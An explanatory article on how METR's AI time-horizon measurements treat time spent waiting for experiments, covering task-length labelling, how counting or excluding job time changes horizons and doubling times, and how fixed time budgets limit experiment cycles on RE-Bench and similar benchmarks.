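# How AI Time-Horizon Measurements Count Time Spent Waiting for Experiments

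## Time horizons and the machine-learning experiment

An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the agent has a stated chance of success, usually 50%. An agent with a time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, more often on shorter tasks and less often on longer ones. An agent here is a language model together with its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, sets its limits and runs it in a loop. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed the measure as a way to compare models of very different ability on one scale. The paper came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and has continued to publish time horizons for new ones. Other tests give a person and an agent the same fixed time on a problem, such as eight hours,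 and compare their best results.

Evaluators now use both kinds of test to judge how far AI could take over AI research. How they measure time matters here because machine-learning researchers often have to wait while computers train and test models, and this waiting makes a task longer without making it harder.

### One experiment cycle

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new way of filtering training text makes a small language model better at answering questions. In one experiment cycle, the researcher chooses an experiment, codes it, runs it, reads the result and decides what to do next. Running the experiment involves at least one job, meaning a training or evaluation run that needs no involvement from the researcher once it has started. The durations below are illustrative, and real ones vary greatly with model size and the number of chips.

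| Stage | Duration | Kind of time |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a filter and a baseline to compare it with | 20 minutes | Active |
| Write the code, try it on a small sample, launch the job | 1 hour | Active |
| Train the model on the filtered text | 4 hours | Waiting |
| Run the trained model on the test questions | 30 minutes | Waiting |
| Read the scores and look through some answers | 25 minutes | Active |
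| Decide what to try next | 15 minutes | Active |

The cycle takes six and a half hours of wall-clock time, the total time from start to finish. Two hours are active time, spent thinking, reading, coding and deciding, and the other four and a half are waiting time. The feedback latency is also four and a half hours, measured from launching the changed version to learning how good it is.

Waiting time includes only the periods when the researcher has stopped working on the task. If the researcher spends the first half-hour of the training run writing code for the next filter, that half-hour counts as active time and the waiting time falls to four hours. The researcher can do less of this when the next step depends on the run's result. It often does, because there is little point in refining a filter before knowing whether it helps.

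### How METR computes a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks. Kwa and colleagues used 170, from three suites:

- SWAA, short for Software Atomic Actions, consists of 66 single-step tasks that take people between one and thirty seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names.
- HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, with lengths from one minute to around 30 hours.
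- RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research engineering, such as cutting the running time of a fine-tuning script, and METR rates each of them at eight hours.

METR assigns each task a length. For most tasks, it pays skilled professionals, called baseliners, to attempt the task, and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, so a single slow attempt counts for less than in an ordinary average. When METR has no successful attempt, a researcher estimates the length.

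The agent then attempts each task several times. The 2025 paper used about eight attempts per task, and the procedure on METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, uses six. METR counts each attempt as a pass or a fail, with no credit for partial progress. Some tasks produce a score on a scale, such as the prediction error of a model the agent has trained, and for those METR sets a passing threshold based on human performance.

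Pass rates fall as tasks get longer. METR describes the fall with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between certainty and zero:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds on a task, and t is how long the task takes a human. The agent's 50% time horizon is h, in the same units as t, and the slope β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logarithm is natural, and the logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. METR knows t for each task beforehand. It fits h and β separately for each agent by finding the pair of values that makes the observed passes and fails most probable. Very similar tasks each get less weight, so that a large family of near-duplicates does not dominate the fit.

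The parameter h is the 50% time horizon, because when a task's length t equals h, log h and log t cancel, and σ(0) is one half. For any other success rate p, METR (2026) gives the horizon as h(1/p − 1)^(1/β) in a post on its modelling assumptions. That formula follows from the curve only if the logarithm is natural. Another base would change the value of β but not h.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in the 2025 paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of around 15 minutes. The second is almost exactly a quarter of the first, which puts β very close to 1. For a task that takes a person four hours, or 240 minutes, the difference in natural logarithms is ln 59 − ln 240 = 4.08 − 5.48 = −1.40, and σ(−1.40) is 0.20. The curve therefore gives the model a one-in-five chance of completing the task.

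The same curve shows why it matters whether waiting is counted. When β is 1, the formula reduces to h / (h + t). If the filtering experiment's length includes only the human's active time, t is two hours and the agent's predicted chance of success is 33%. If it also includes the time spent waiting for jobs to run, t is six and a half hours and the chance drops to 13%, although the experiment is the same. The labelled lengths also affect the horizon, h, because it comes from fitting the curve to labelled tasks. A pass on this task raises h more if the task is labelled six and a half hours than if it is labelled two.

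### What the number means

The only duration in the time-horizon formula, t, is the time a human takes. METR says on its own page that a time horizon of eight hours does not mean the agent can run unattended for eight hours, though people often read it that way. A pass after ten minutes and a pass after three hours count the same, provided both stay within METR's limits on time and on the amount of text the model may process. According to METR, agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

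In a later post for METR, one of the 2025 paper's main authors described the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task on this definition, because the work is not serial and a thousand people could finish it in an hour. A long task in METR's sense is closer to debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A chain of experiments has the same structure when each experiment depends on the result of the one before.

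An agent can succeed consistently on some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and fail consistently on others. METR looked at how an agent running GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on roughly a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the uncertainty behind the 50% is therefore about which task of a given length the agent faces.

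A 50% success rate is also a low standard for handing work over to a model. In METR's estimates from early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about twelve hours but an 80% horizon of only a little over one hour. Where errors are serious or hard to spot, some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, and METR has too few tasks to measure a horizon at anything close to that level.

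### Where horizons stand

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019 (212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days). Growth has since been faster. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, had a horizon of about four hours and 49 minutes, and two and a half months later Opus 4.6 reached twelve hours.

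By then METR was running out of hard tasks. Its suite had grown to about 230 tasks, but none was longer than 30 hours and few came near that. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gave the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra advised against taking the twelve-hour figure literally, because there are few long tasks and their lengths are more often guessed than measured. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

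The twelve-hour estimate still gives a rough idea of the recent pace. Going from one hour to twelve takes about 3.6 doublings, or about one every three months over the eleven months from March 2025 to February 2026. Using the ends of the interval for Opus 4.6 instead of twelve hours gives doubling times of 1.8 and 4.6 months.

In November 2026 METR published an update with new tasks. METR estimates that some would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and others are more open-ended (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues judged in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

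Some of these numbers are more reliable than others, and the horizon of a single model is imprecise. METR found that replacing Opus 4.6's occasional failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes lowered its 50% horizon from twelve hours to nine. The failures had raised the horizon because the logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so a few of them flatten the whole curve. A flatter curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length, where there are hardly any tasks to constrain it. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

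The growth rate is more robust than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis and carried through the uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off by as much as one person typically differs from another. That is a large assumption, but a consistent policy of counting or excluding waiting time could introduce this kind of error, at least for tasks with long jobs.

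Another problem arises when comparing doublings at different points on the scale. The formula depends only on the ratio of t to h, so it treats the step from three minutes to 30 as equal to the step from 30 minutes to five hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and used the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with human time. Difficulty hardly rises between two minutes and 30, but elsewhere it rises roughly with the logarithm of human time. The gain from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the gain from 30 minutes to five hours. Current horizons are well above 30 minutes, so the flaw affects the early part of the trend more than the recent part.

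Kwa and colleagues thought in 2025 that substantial automation of AI research and development was likely once horizons reached tens of hours. The twelve-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 is close to that range, and its interval extends well into it. But an agent that can complete a piece of research may not complete it much sooner than a person would. If an agent did the two active hours of the filtering experiment in ten minutes, twelve times as fast as the researcher, the jobs would still take four and a half hours. The full cycle would shrink from six and a half hours to four hours and 40 minutes, a saving of 28%.

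Time horizons cannot give that second figure. The METR author pointed out that converting a horizon into a speed-up requires recording how long people spend prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves. METR has begun to collect this kind of evidence. In the pilot for its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active time to speed up a fine-tuning script with the help of one of two Anthropic models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The budget was in active hours, so this ratio does not show how much elapsed time the newer model saved. Researchers therefore need separate evidence for whether an agent can finish a task and how much elapsed time it saves.

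## How human task length is timed, and whether waiting counts

METR measures time horizons by how long tasks take humans. A twelve-hour horizon therefore includes some waiting if METR kept the clock running while people waited for a computer to finish a job, and only working time if it stopped the clock.

### Four clocks on one task

Suppose a researcher starts a task at 9:00, sets up an experiment and launches a training job at 11:00. The researcher waits until the job finishes at 16:00, then reads the results until 17:00. The task takes three hours of active time and five hours of waiting, so its wall-clock time is eight hours.

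Suppose the researcher instead starts at 15:00, launches the job at 17:00 and goes home. The job finishes at 22:00, and the researcher reads the results between 9:00 and 10:00 the next morning. Active time is still three hours and waiting time still five, so wall-clock time is still eight. But calendar time is 19 hours, because it also includes the 11 hours overnight when neither the researcher nor the computer was working on the task. On longer projects, calendar time also includes weekends, holidays and time spent on other work.

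Someone timing this task could justify recording three, eight or 19 hours. The task takes three hours of labour, one person could finish it on that hardware in eight hours at the soonest, and the result took 19 hours to arrive.

Whether waiting counts matters when people translate horizons into everyday terms. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the revised version of the paper that introduced time horizons, counts a month as 167 working hours. That is a fair conversion for hours of work, but computers also run at night and on weekends, so 167 hours of continuous training takes just under a week. A project with 30 hours of active work and 137 hours of training would come to 167 hours on a wall-clock timer, or a month by this conversion, although one person could finish it within two weeks.

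### How METR sets a task's length

For the 2025 paper, METR used more than 800 baseline attempts totaling 2,529 hours. The baseliners on HCAST, the suite with most of the longer tasks, worked in the same computing environment as the agents. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and discarded attempts that used forbidden AI tools. It asked baseliners to work as quickly as possible and paid bonuses both for succeeding and for beating other baseliners' times.

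The other two suites follow different rules. METR staff did the SWAA tasks in a custom web application that stopped the timer as soon as they chose an answer. RE-Bench tasks have a fixed label of eight hours.

People made 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks and succeeded in 286. METR calculates task lengths from only the successes, so about half of the attempts go unused. A failed attempt still carries some information, because someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take longer than that. Medical researchers use a method called survival analysis to handle the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends. David Rein, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, agreed in a podcast interview (AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, 2026) that failures provide some information about difficulty, but he thought METR would need more attempts to use them well.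 Thomas Kwa, another co-author, gave a further reason in a post for METR: baseliners often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task.

ErnestScribbler found that taking failed human attempts into account, rather than leaving them out, raises horizons by 28% to 47%. METR itself adjusted for failures in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which applied the method to other benchmarks. Where researchers had a human success rate for a task, they used it to adjust the task's estimated duration, on the grounds that a task people often fail is harder than its successful times suggest.

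According to Kwa's post, using the ordinary arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would make average times about 25% longer.

For 21 of the 97 HCAST tasks in the 2025 paper, a METR researcher estimated the length because nobody had attempted the task or everyone who tried had failed. The researcher could consult an expert, look at how long similar tasks had taken, or use the times of informal test runs that did not meet the conditions for a baseline. One task whose length Rein believed METR had only estimated asks for two inputs that produce the same output from a modified version of MD5, an old hashing algorithm. A solver has to know which published attack on MD5 applies and work out how to adapt it.

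METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) quantifies the error in both measured and estimated task lengths. METR compared baseliners who had succeeded at the same task and found that about 80% of individual times fall within a factor of three of the task's "true" length. Under METR's error model, if four successful attempts at a task are averaged, 80% of the averages should fall within a factor of about 1.65. For tasks that a researcher had estimated before anyone completed them, about 80% of the estimates fell within a factor of four.

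Random errors of this size also distort the top of the scale. The longest labels are disproportionately likely to be too long, because an overestimate is one way for a task to end up there. METR tried to correct for this statistically and got 50% horizons about 30% lower for the leading models, though it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. In a cruder check, METR capped every label at eight hours, which lowered recent horizons by 10% to 15%.

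Estimates become harder to avoid as tasks get longer. Two full-length attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, more than all of METR's baselining for the 2025 paper. METR's tasks reached this range in November 2026. For a machine-learning task of that length, an estimator has to judge both how much work a person would have to do and how long the jobs would run.

### Whether the timer runs during a job

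Kwa and colleagues describe how HCAST tasks were baselined but don't say whether the timer keeps running while a baseliner waits for a job. METR's measurements page has no rule for jobs either, so readers have to infer the answer from the rest of the procedure.

| Measurement | Source of the length | Treatment of jobs |
|---|---|---|
| SWAA | Timer that stops at the answer | No jobs to wait for |
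| HCAST tasks with successful baselines | Geometric mean of attempt times | No stated rule, probably included |
| HCAST tasks without successful baselines | Researcher's estimate | No stated rule, could go either way |
| RE-Bench | Fixed label of eight hours | Almost certainly included |
| METR's 2026 uplift pilot | Budget of eight hours of active time | Presumably excluded |

The timer seems to have kept running during the HCAST baselines while people waited for jobs to finish. The paper refers to the duration of each attempt without mentioning any subtractions, and METR paid people to finish sooner than their competitors. That bonus gives a baseliner a reason to train a smaller model or stop a run early only if waiting counts. If the timer stopped for jobs, the baseliner could even gain by letting the computer try many options. This evidence is not conclusive, since METR could have had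 a rule for pauses that it did not think worth describing.

The evidence is stronger for RE-Bench. One of its tasks is to restore a neural network's scrambled embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its vocabulary. Rein told AXRP that people can approach this through data analysis or by fine-tuning the model, which involves launching jobs. METR sets the passing score from people who spent between seven and nine hours on a task, so the eight hours include any time they spent waiting for jobs to run.

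Whether waiting counts is least certain when researchers estimate a task's length. An estimate based on an informal test run probably includes whatever waiting the tester did. One based on the difficulty of the work might leave it out, especially if the estimator pictured a skilled person solving the problem and ignored the machine's running time. Two estimators could agree on every step of a task and still disagree about its length. METR's comparison of estimates with baseline times would capture some of this disagreement, but only as part of the general error, and only for tasks that people had completed.

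METR separates active time from waiting when its question requires it, as in its uplift pilot, where it set the budget in "active human time". If the clock stops while jobs run, as the phrase suggests, the pilot's eight-hour budget allows more time than eight hours on RE-Bench. With the same mix of work and waiting as in the eight-hour example above, eight active hours would take more than 21 hours of wall-clock time.

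### Recorded hours and human labour

Kwa defined a horizon by the "serial human labor" an AI can replace. In the eight-hour example, that comes to three hours. If the timer ran throughout, METR would record eight hours, 2.7 times as long.

The difference is probably small on most software tasks. A programmer fixing a bug may run the tests dozens of times, but if each run takes a few seconds, nearly all of the recorded time is work. Even a long wait makes no difference if the researcher spends all of it on other useful work for the task, but the two figures differ when the researcher can only wait.

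Researchers do some work only because an experiment is slow. While waiting for a result, a researcher may prepare a second experiment in case the first fails. If the first succeeds, the researcher never runs the second, and on faster hardware would not have prepared it. Even a timer that measured active time perfectly would include this preparation.

Adding people does not speed up a training run, so the run seems to count as part of a long task under METR's criterion, which excludes work that many people could easily divide between them. But a training run requires no labour while it runs, and Kwa's definition measures labour.

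When Rein discussed what task length stands for on AXRP, his interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that multiplying 67 by 34 by hand and solving a simple differential equation may take about the same couple of minutes for people who know how, although far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein replied that METR wants to factor out how much expertise a task needs. He said one rough intuition for what remains is the number of actions the task requires, though he thought this would be hard to pin down. Counted that way, a five-hour training job adds perhaps two actions, launching the job and checking that it has finished, even though it adds five hours to the clock.

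Counting the time that jobs run also makes the label depend on the hardware. If new chips halve the training time in the example, the task's wall-clock length falls from eight hours to five and a half, while its active time stays at three. An agent that passes the task would then get less credit for the same work. It would get more credit if the researcher had to share the chips and the job spent three hours in a queue. This reason alone makes active time the better label for measuring what agents can do, although wall-clock time is still the right one for someone who wants to know when a result will arrive.

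### What happens to horizons without the waiting

The simplest case is one in which waiting makes up the same share of every task. Call that share φ. A task with recorded length t then has an active time of a = (1 − φ)t, so t = a / (1 − φ). Putting this into METR's curve gives

p = σ(β(log h − log t)) = σ(β(log((1 − φ)h) − log a))

The curve has the same form and slope β as before, with (1 − φ)h in place of h. The 50% horizon in active time is therefore (1 − φ)h, even though the agent passed and failed the same tasks.

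If five-eighths of every task were waiting, as in the example, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about twelve hours would become four and a half hours of active time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes would become 22 minutes. Both horizons would shrink by the same factor, so Opus 4.6's would still be about twelve times as long, and the doubling time would not change.

A constant share is unlikely, though. A one-hour task leaves no room for a five-hour job, while a task of several days may contain several of them. Suppose instead that active time grows as a power of recorded length:

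a = c·t^γ, with γ below 1

Here c is a constant that fixes the units. Taking logarithms gives log t = (log a − log c) / γ, and METR's curve becomes

p = σ((β/γ)(log(c·h^γ) − log a))

The horizon in active time is now c·h^γ, where h is the recorded horizon. When h doubles, the active horizon grows by a factor of only 2^γ, so it takes 1/γ times as long to double. With γ = 0.8, that factor is 1.74, and the doubling time of 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 would become 3.6 / 0.8 = 4.5 months. Horizons would then grow about sixfold over a year instead of tenfold.

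The value 0.8 is an illustration, not a measurement. The table below shows what it implies if one-hour tasks involve no waiting at all.

| Recorded length | Active time | Share spent waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 0% |
| 8 hours | 5.3 hours | 34% |
| 30 hours | 15.2 hours | 49% |
| 100 hours | 39.8 hours | 60% |

These shares would be normal for research based on training runs, but they are surely too high for ordinary programming. The formula also fails for tasks shorter than one hour, because it would make active time longer than the recorded time. For those tasks, it is simplest to assume that all of the recorded time is active.

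The slope also changes from β to β/γ. A steeper curve brings the 80% horizon closer to the 50% horizon. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon on the recorded clock and about a third of it on the active clock. Part of the gap between the two horizons would then come from how METR timed the tasks.

Kwa argued in his post for METR that errors in task length would not affect the doubling time much, even if they grew with length, because the longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest. A rough calculation supports this for the long-run trend. Suppose waiting doubles the recorded length of the longest tasks and adds nothing to the shortest, with the effect growing evenly on a logarithmic scale in between. The exponent γ is then 1 − log 2 / log 10,000, or 0.92, and removing the waiting lengthens the doubling time by 8%. The original estimate of 212 days would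 become 229, which is well within its confidence interval.

The recent trend, from one hour to about twelve, covers a much narrower range. If waiting doubles the recorded length of twelve-hour tasks and adds nothing to one-hour tasks, γ over this range is 1 − log 2 / log 12, or 0.72. Removing the waiting would then lengthen the doubling time by 39%, from about three months to a little over four. An error that hardly changes the trend since 2019 could therefore account for a good part of the apparent acceleration. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, has raised a more general concern. Most of the longer tasks have no baselines, so if the estimates of their length are systematically too long or too short, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

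Something similar may already have happened with SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real open-source software projects. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to it, using annotators' estimates of how long each fix would take. Horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. They suggest this may be because the annotators underestimated the time needed for easier problems by more than for harder ones. Progress looks faster when labels are too short for the easiest tasks or too long for the hardest, because either error stretches the range of task lengths.

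METR's actual suite doesn't fit either formula neatly, because many of its tasks are ordinary programming with little or no waiting, and the tasks with long-running jobs are probably concentrated among the machine-learning problems. Removing the waiting would move those tasks down the task-length scale and leave the rest where they are.

Changing the recorded length of even a few tasks could matter. When METR recomputed Opus 4.6's horizon without the 34 tasks whose details are public, it fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR attributed almost all of the drop to the five RE-Bench tasks among the 34. Opus 4.6 had done very well on those five, and each pass counted as a success on an eight-hour task. If baseliners spent a large part of their eight hours waiting, relabelling the tasks by active time would also lower the horizon. The 40% is not an estimate of that effect,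 because METR removed the tasks rather than relabelling them.

To find the size of the drop, METR would need the active time from each attempt, because subtracting a job's length from a task's labeled length gives the wrong answer. Suppose two baseliners each wait five hours for the same job, and one works for one hour and the other for nine. Their recorded times are 6 and 14 hours, with a geometric mean of 9.2 hours. Subtracting the five-hour job leaves 4.2 hours, but the geometric mean of their active times is 3 hours. For HCAST, METR's screen recordings may show when each baseliner was working or waiting. Tasks with estimated lengths have no such record, so someone would have to estimate their active time separately.

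## Fixed time budgets and the number of experiments that fit in them

Tests with a fixed time budget score the best result a person or agent has when the time is up. Nobody has to decide when the task is finished, so these tests suit open-ended problems such as speeding up a training script, where further improvement is nearly always possible.

A wall-clock budget includes time spent waiting for experiments. A two-hour training run uses up two hours of an eight-hour budget, whether a person or an agent launched it. The length of the runs therefore limits how many experiments either can learn from before time runs out.

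### Humans and agents on RE-Bench

METR published *RE-Bench* (Wijk et al., 2024) to compare agents with human experts at machine-learning research engineering. A program scores solutions to each of its seven problems on a continuous scale, so partial improvements earn partial credit. The paper reports 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. About a quarter of the attempts matched or beat a strong reference solution, so eight hours was not enough for most experts to find all the available improvements.

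Whether human experts or AI agents scored higher depended on the time budget. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

Those totals add up separate attempts and count only the best score, so 32 human hours meant four eight-hour attempts, while an agent could divide the same total into 64 half-hour attempts. The agents of 2024 often did better with many fresh starts than with one long run. This is likely because a fresh start helps when an agent repeats failed actions or stops too early, two problems that Kwa and colleagues later found when they examined failed runs on METR's tasks. Of 31 failures by an agent using a late-2023 version of GPT-4, 12 came from repeating actions that had already failed. Of 32 failures by the newer o1,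 only two were of that kind, but in 16 the agent gave up or submitted an answer too early.

These results are for models that are now two years old. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found that current models usually match or beat the skilled humans METR tested on coding and optimization tasks. In an optimization task, the goal is to get the best possible score on some measure, such as running time. RE-Bench consists largely of such tasks, so the lead people had at eight hours in 2024 seems to have mostly disappeared for this kind of work. People are still ahead on some work that is harder to score. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

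METR now gives optimization tasks a lot of weight when assessing new models. In its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on information from Anthropic and on the model's strong performance in a "Budget NanoGPT Speedrun", a contest to train a small language model more efficiently. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

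### How an eight-hour budget became an eight-hour task

RE-Bench also contributes to time horizons, although it was not built for them. To fit its logistic curve, METR needs a human time for each task and a pass or fail for each attempt, and RE-Bench has neither. On HCAST, METR records how long a baseliner takes to reach a target score. On RE-Bench, METR told baseliners to get the best score they could, so most had no reason to stop before their time ran out.

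METR filled both gaps by convention. It labeled the tasks as eight hours long and set the pass mark at the mean score of the human runs that lasted between seven and nine hours. The eight hours are therefore a budget that METR chose, and the pass mark is the average score people had reached when it ran out. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, which republishes METR's results, describes all three of METR's suites as having human completion times. Most readers would understand a task length that way, but the RE-Bench label is not a completion time.

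A time budget can be very different from a completion time. Suppose five people each work on a problem for eight hours and end with scores of 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The mean, 0.6, becomes the pass mark. The person who ended on 0.9 had reached 0.6 after three hours, the person who ended on 0.7 reached it after five, the person who ended on 0.6 reached it only at the end, and the other two never reached it.

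If METR applied its HCAST rule to these people, the task's length would be the geometric mean of the three successful times, which is 4.9 hours instead of eight. The rule can never give a RE-Bench task a length above the budget, because every success happens within the budget. But it leaves out the two people who would have needed longer. The median time for all five people is exactly eight hours, so the label is right by the median.

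The label would be too short with other scores. If the five people had ended on 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 1.6, the mean would again be 0.6, but only one of them would have reached it, and the middle person would have needed more than eight hours to reach it. Whether the label is too long or too short depends on how unevenly the scores are spread and on what the length is supposed to represent.

The budget also affects which agents pass. If METR had paid for two-hour attempts, it could have labelled the same seven problems as two-hour tasks and set lower pass marks. In 2024 the best agents scored far higher than people at two hours and slightly lower at eight, so they would probably have passed many of the two-hour versions while failing the eight-hour ones. Either version would be a legitimate point on METR's curve.

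METR's rule of giving no credit for partial progress particularly affects RE-Bench. Kwa and colleagues note that early 2025 models were still below human level on it, so their partial progress usually scored zero. When the researchers repeated the analysis with continuous scores, the apparently faster growth of 2024 and early 2025 remained.

A small improvement in score can take an agent past the pass marks and turn its failures into successes on tasks labeled as eight hours long. There are few other tasks of that length to balance these results, which is why Claude Opus 4.6's horizon depended so heavily on five RE-Bench tasks. Score differences above the mark, like those below it, have no effect, so an agent that doubles the human score gets no more credit than one that barely matches it.

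### How many cycles fit in a budget

A simple formula gives the number of experiment cycles that someone can complete within a wall-clock budget:

N = B / (d + j)

Here B is the budget, d is the active time in each cycle and j is the time its job takes. Only complete cycles count, so N is rounded down.

Suppose a person and an agent each have eight hours (480 minutes), and each cycle takes 40 minutes of active time for the person and four for the agent. This tenfold difference is in line with Wijk and colleagues' 2024 finding that agents could produce and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people. If each job takes one minute to run, the person completes 11 full cycles (480/41) and the agent completes 96 (480/5). If each job takes two hours, both complete three full cycles (480/160 for the person and 480/124 for the agent).

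| Job time | Person's cycles | Agent's cycles | Ratio before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 11 | 96 | 8.2 |
| 10 minutes | 9 | 34 | 3.6 |
| 30 minutes | 6 | 14 | 2.1 |
| 1 hour | 4 | 7 | 1.6 |
| 2 hours | 3 | 3 | 1.3 |
| 4 hours | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |

The ratio in the last column is (40 + j)/(4 + j), which does not depend on the budget. In general, an agent completes r times as many cycles as a person when

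j = (d_person − r·d_agent) / (r − 1)

With these numbers, the agent has a fivefold advantage when jobs take five minutes and a twofold advantage when they take 32 minutes. With two-hour jobs, even an agent that needed no active time would complete only four cycles in eight hours.

A longer budget makes small differences visible. With two-hour jobs, the agent and the person each complete three cycles in eight hours. The agent finishes its third after 372 minutes and is 16 minutes short of finishing a fourth when time runs out. Over 24 hours, it completes 11 cycles and the person completes nine.

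The formula assumes that jobs run one after another and that nobody does useful work on the task while a job is running. Running several jobs at once changes the result, especially for the agent. Suppose eight two-hour jobs can run side by side, and each needs its own preparation and reading. A person would spend 320 minutes working on a batch of eight and two hours waiting for it, so only one batch would fit in the budget. The agent would spend 32 minutes working and the same two hours waiting, so three batches would fit. The agent would then have 24 results and the person eight, although the agent could still change direction only after each batch.

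The formula also treats j as fixed, but on tasks where the aim is to make a script run faster, j falls as the work succeeds. If the agent in the example cuts a ten-minute job to five, its cycle shrinks from 14 minutes to nine, and it can run 56% more experiments per hour. The same improvement lets the person run only 11% more. An early speedup therefore gives a larger proportional gain to whoever spends less active time on each cycle.

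If a budget counts only active time, as in METR's uplift pilot, the clock stops during jobs and the number of cycles is B/d. The person in the example would complete 12 cycles in eight active hours however long the jobs took. With two-hour jobs, those 12 cycles would take 32 hours of wall-clock time. Such a budget is good for measuring how much an AI model helps with the human share of the work, but unlike a wall-clock budget, it doesn't show the effect of job length.

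### Splitting one budget into short attempts

The half-hour attempts of 2024 make sense only when jobs are short. An agent that spends four active minutes per cycle and runs one-minute jobs completes 96 cycles in a single eight-hour run. Splitting the same eight hours into 16 half-hour attempts also gives 96 cycles, six per attempt. With 20-minute jobs, only one cycle fits in each half-hour attempt, so the total is 16 instead of the 20 that fit in a single run, and the agent never gets to use what it learned from a result. With 30-minute jobs, no attempt is long enough to produce a result.

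When jobs are short enough, many attempts can make up for a low chance of success in each. If a half-hour attempt has a 5% chance of finding a very good solution, then 64 independent attempts will find at least one with probability

1 − 0.95^64 = 96%

This depends on whether the evaluator can tell which attempt was best. On RE-Bench, the scoring program does that quickly. If judging each result requires another long training run, comparing 64 candidates could take longer than producing them.

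A person can't easily use the same strategy, because someone who starts the same problem again remembers the first attempt, so the second one isn't independent. Hiring 64 experts for half an hour each would avoid this, but they would spend most of that time reading the instructions. RE-Bench's 32-hour comparison therefore tested two ways of using time as well as two kinds of worker. It compared the best of a few long human attempts with the best of many agent attempts, each starting from scratch, so it did not measure what either would do with 32 hours of continuous work.

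### Budgets and jobs in other benchmarks

Two other benchmarks give agents a fixed amount of wall-clock time. MLE-bench, which OpenAI released in 2024, consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. Agents normally have 24 hours for each competition. PostTrainBench gives an agent ten hours and one high-end graphics processor to improve a small language model through further training.

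The agent largely decides how long its jobs take. On MLE-bench it can train a small model in minutes or a large one for most of the day, depending on the competition and the method it picks. The table shows how many cycles fit in each budget if the agent needs four minutes of active time per cycle. The job times are the same illustrative ones as before.

| Benchmark | Budget | Cycles with 10-minute jobs | Cycles with 2-hour jobs |
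|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 8 hours | 34 | 3 |
| PostTrainBench | 10 hours | 42 | 4 |
| MLE-bench | 24 hours | 102 | 11 |

The differences between the columns are larger than those between the rows. An agent with eight hours and ten-minute jobs gets about three times as many results as one with 24 hours and two-hour jobs. The budget alone is therefore a poor guide to how much trial and error a benchmark allows.

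Because job length is partly a choice, such a benchmark measures, among other skills, how well an agent uses its budget. On PostTrainBench, an agent could spend all ten hours on 20-minute trials and complete 25 of them. It could also stop after 15 trials and use the remaining four hours to train on the best recipe. The second plan gives it fewer chances to find a good recipe but allows a longer final training run. A person with the same budget has to make the same choice but can complete fewer trials.

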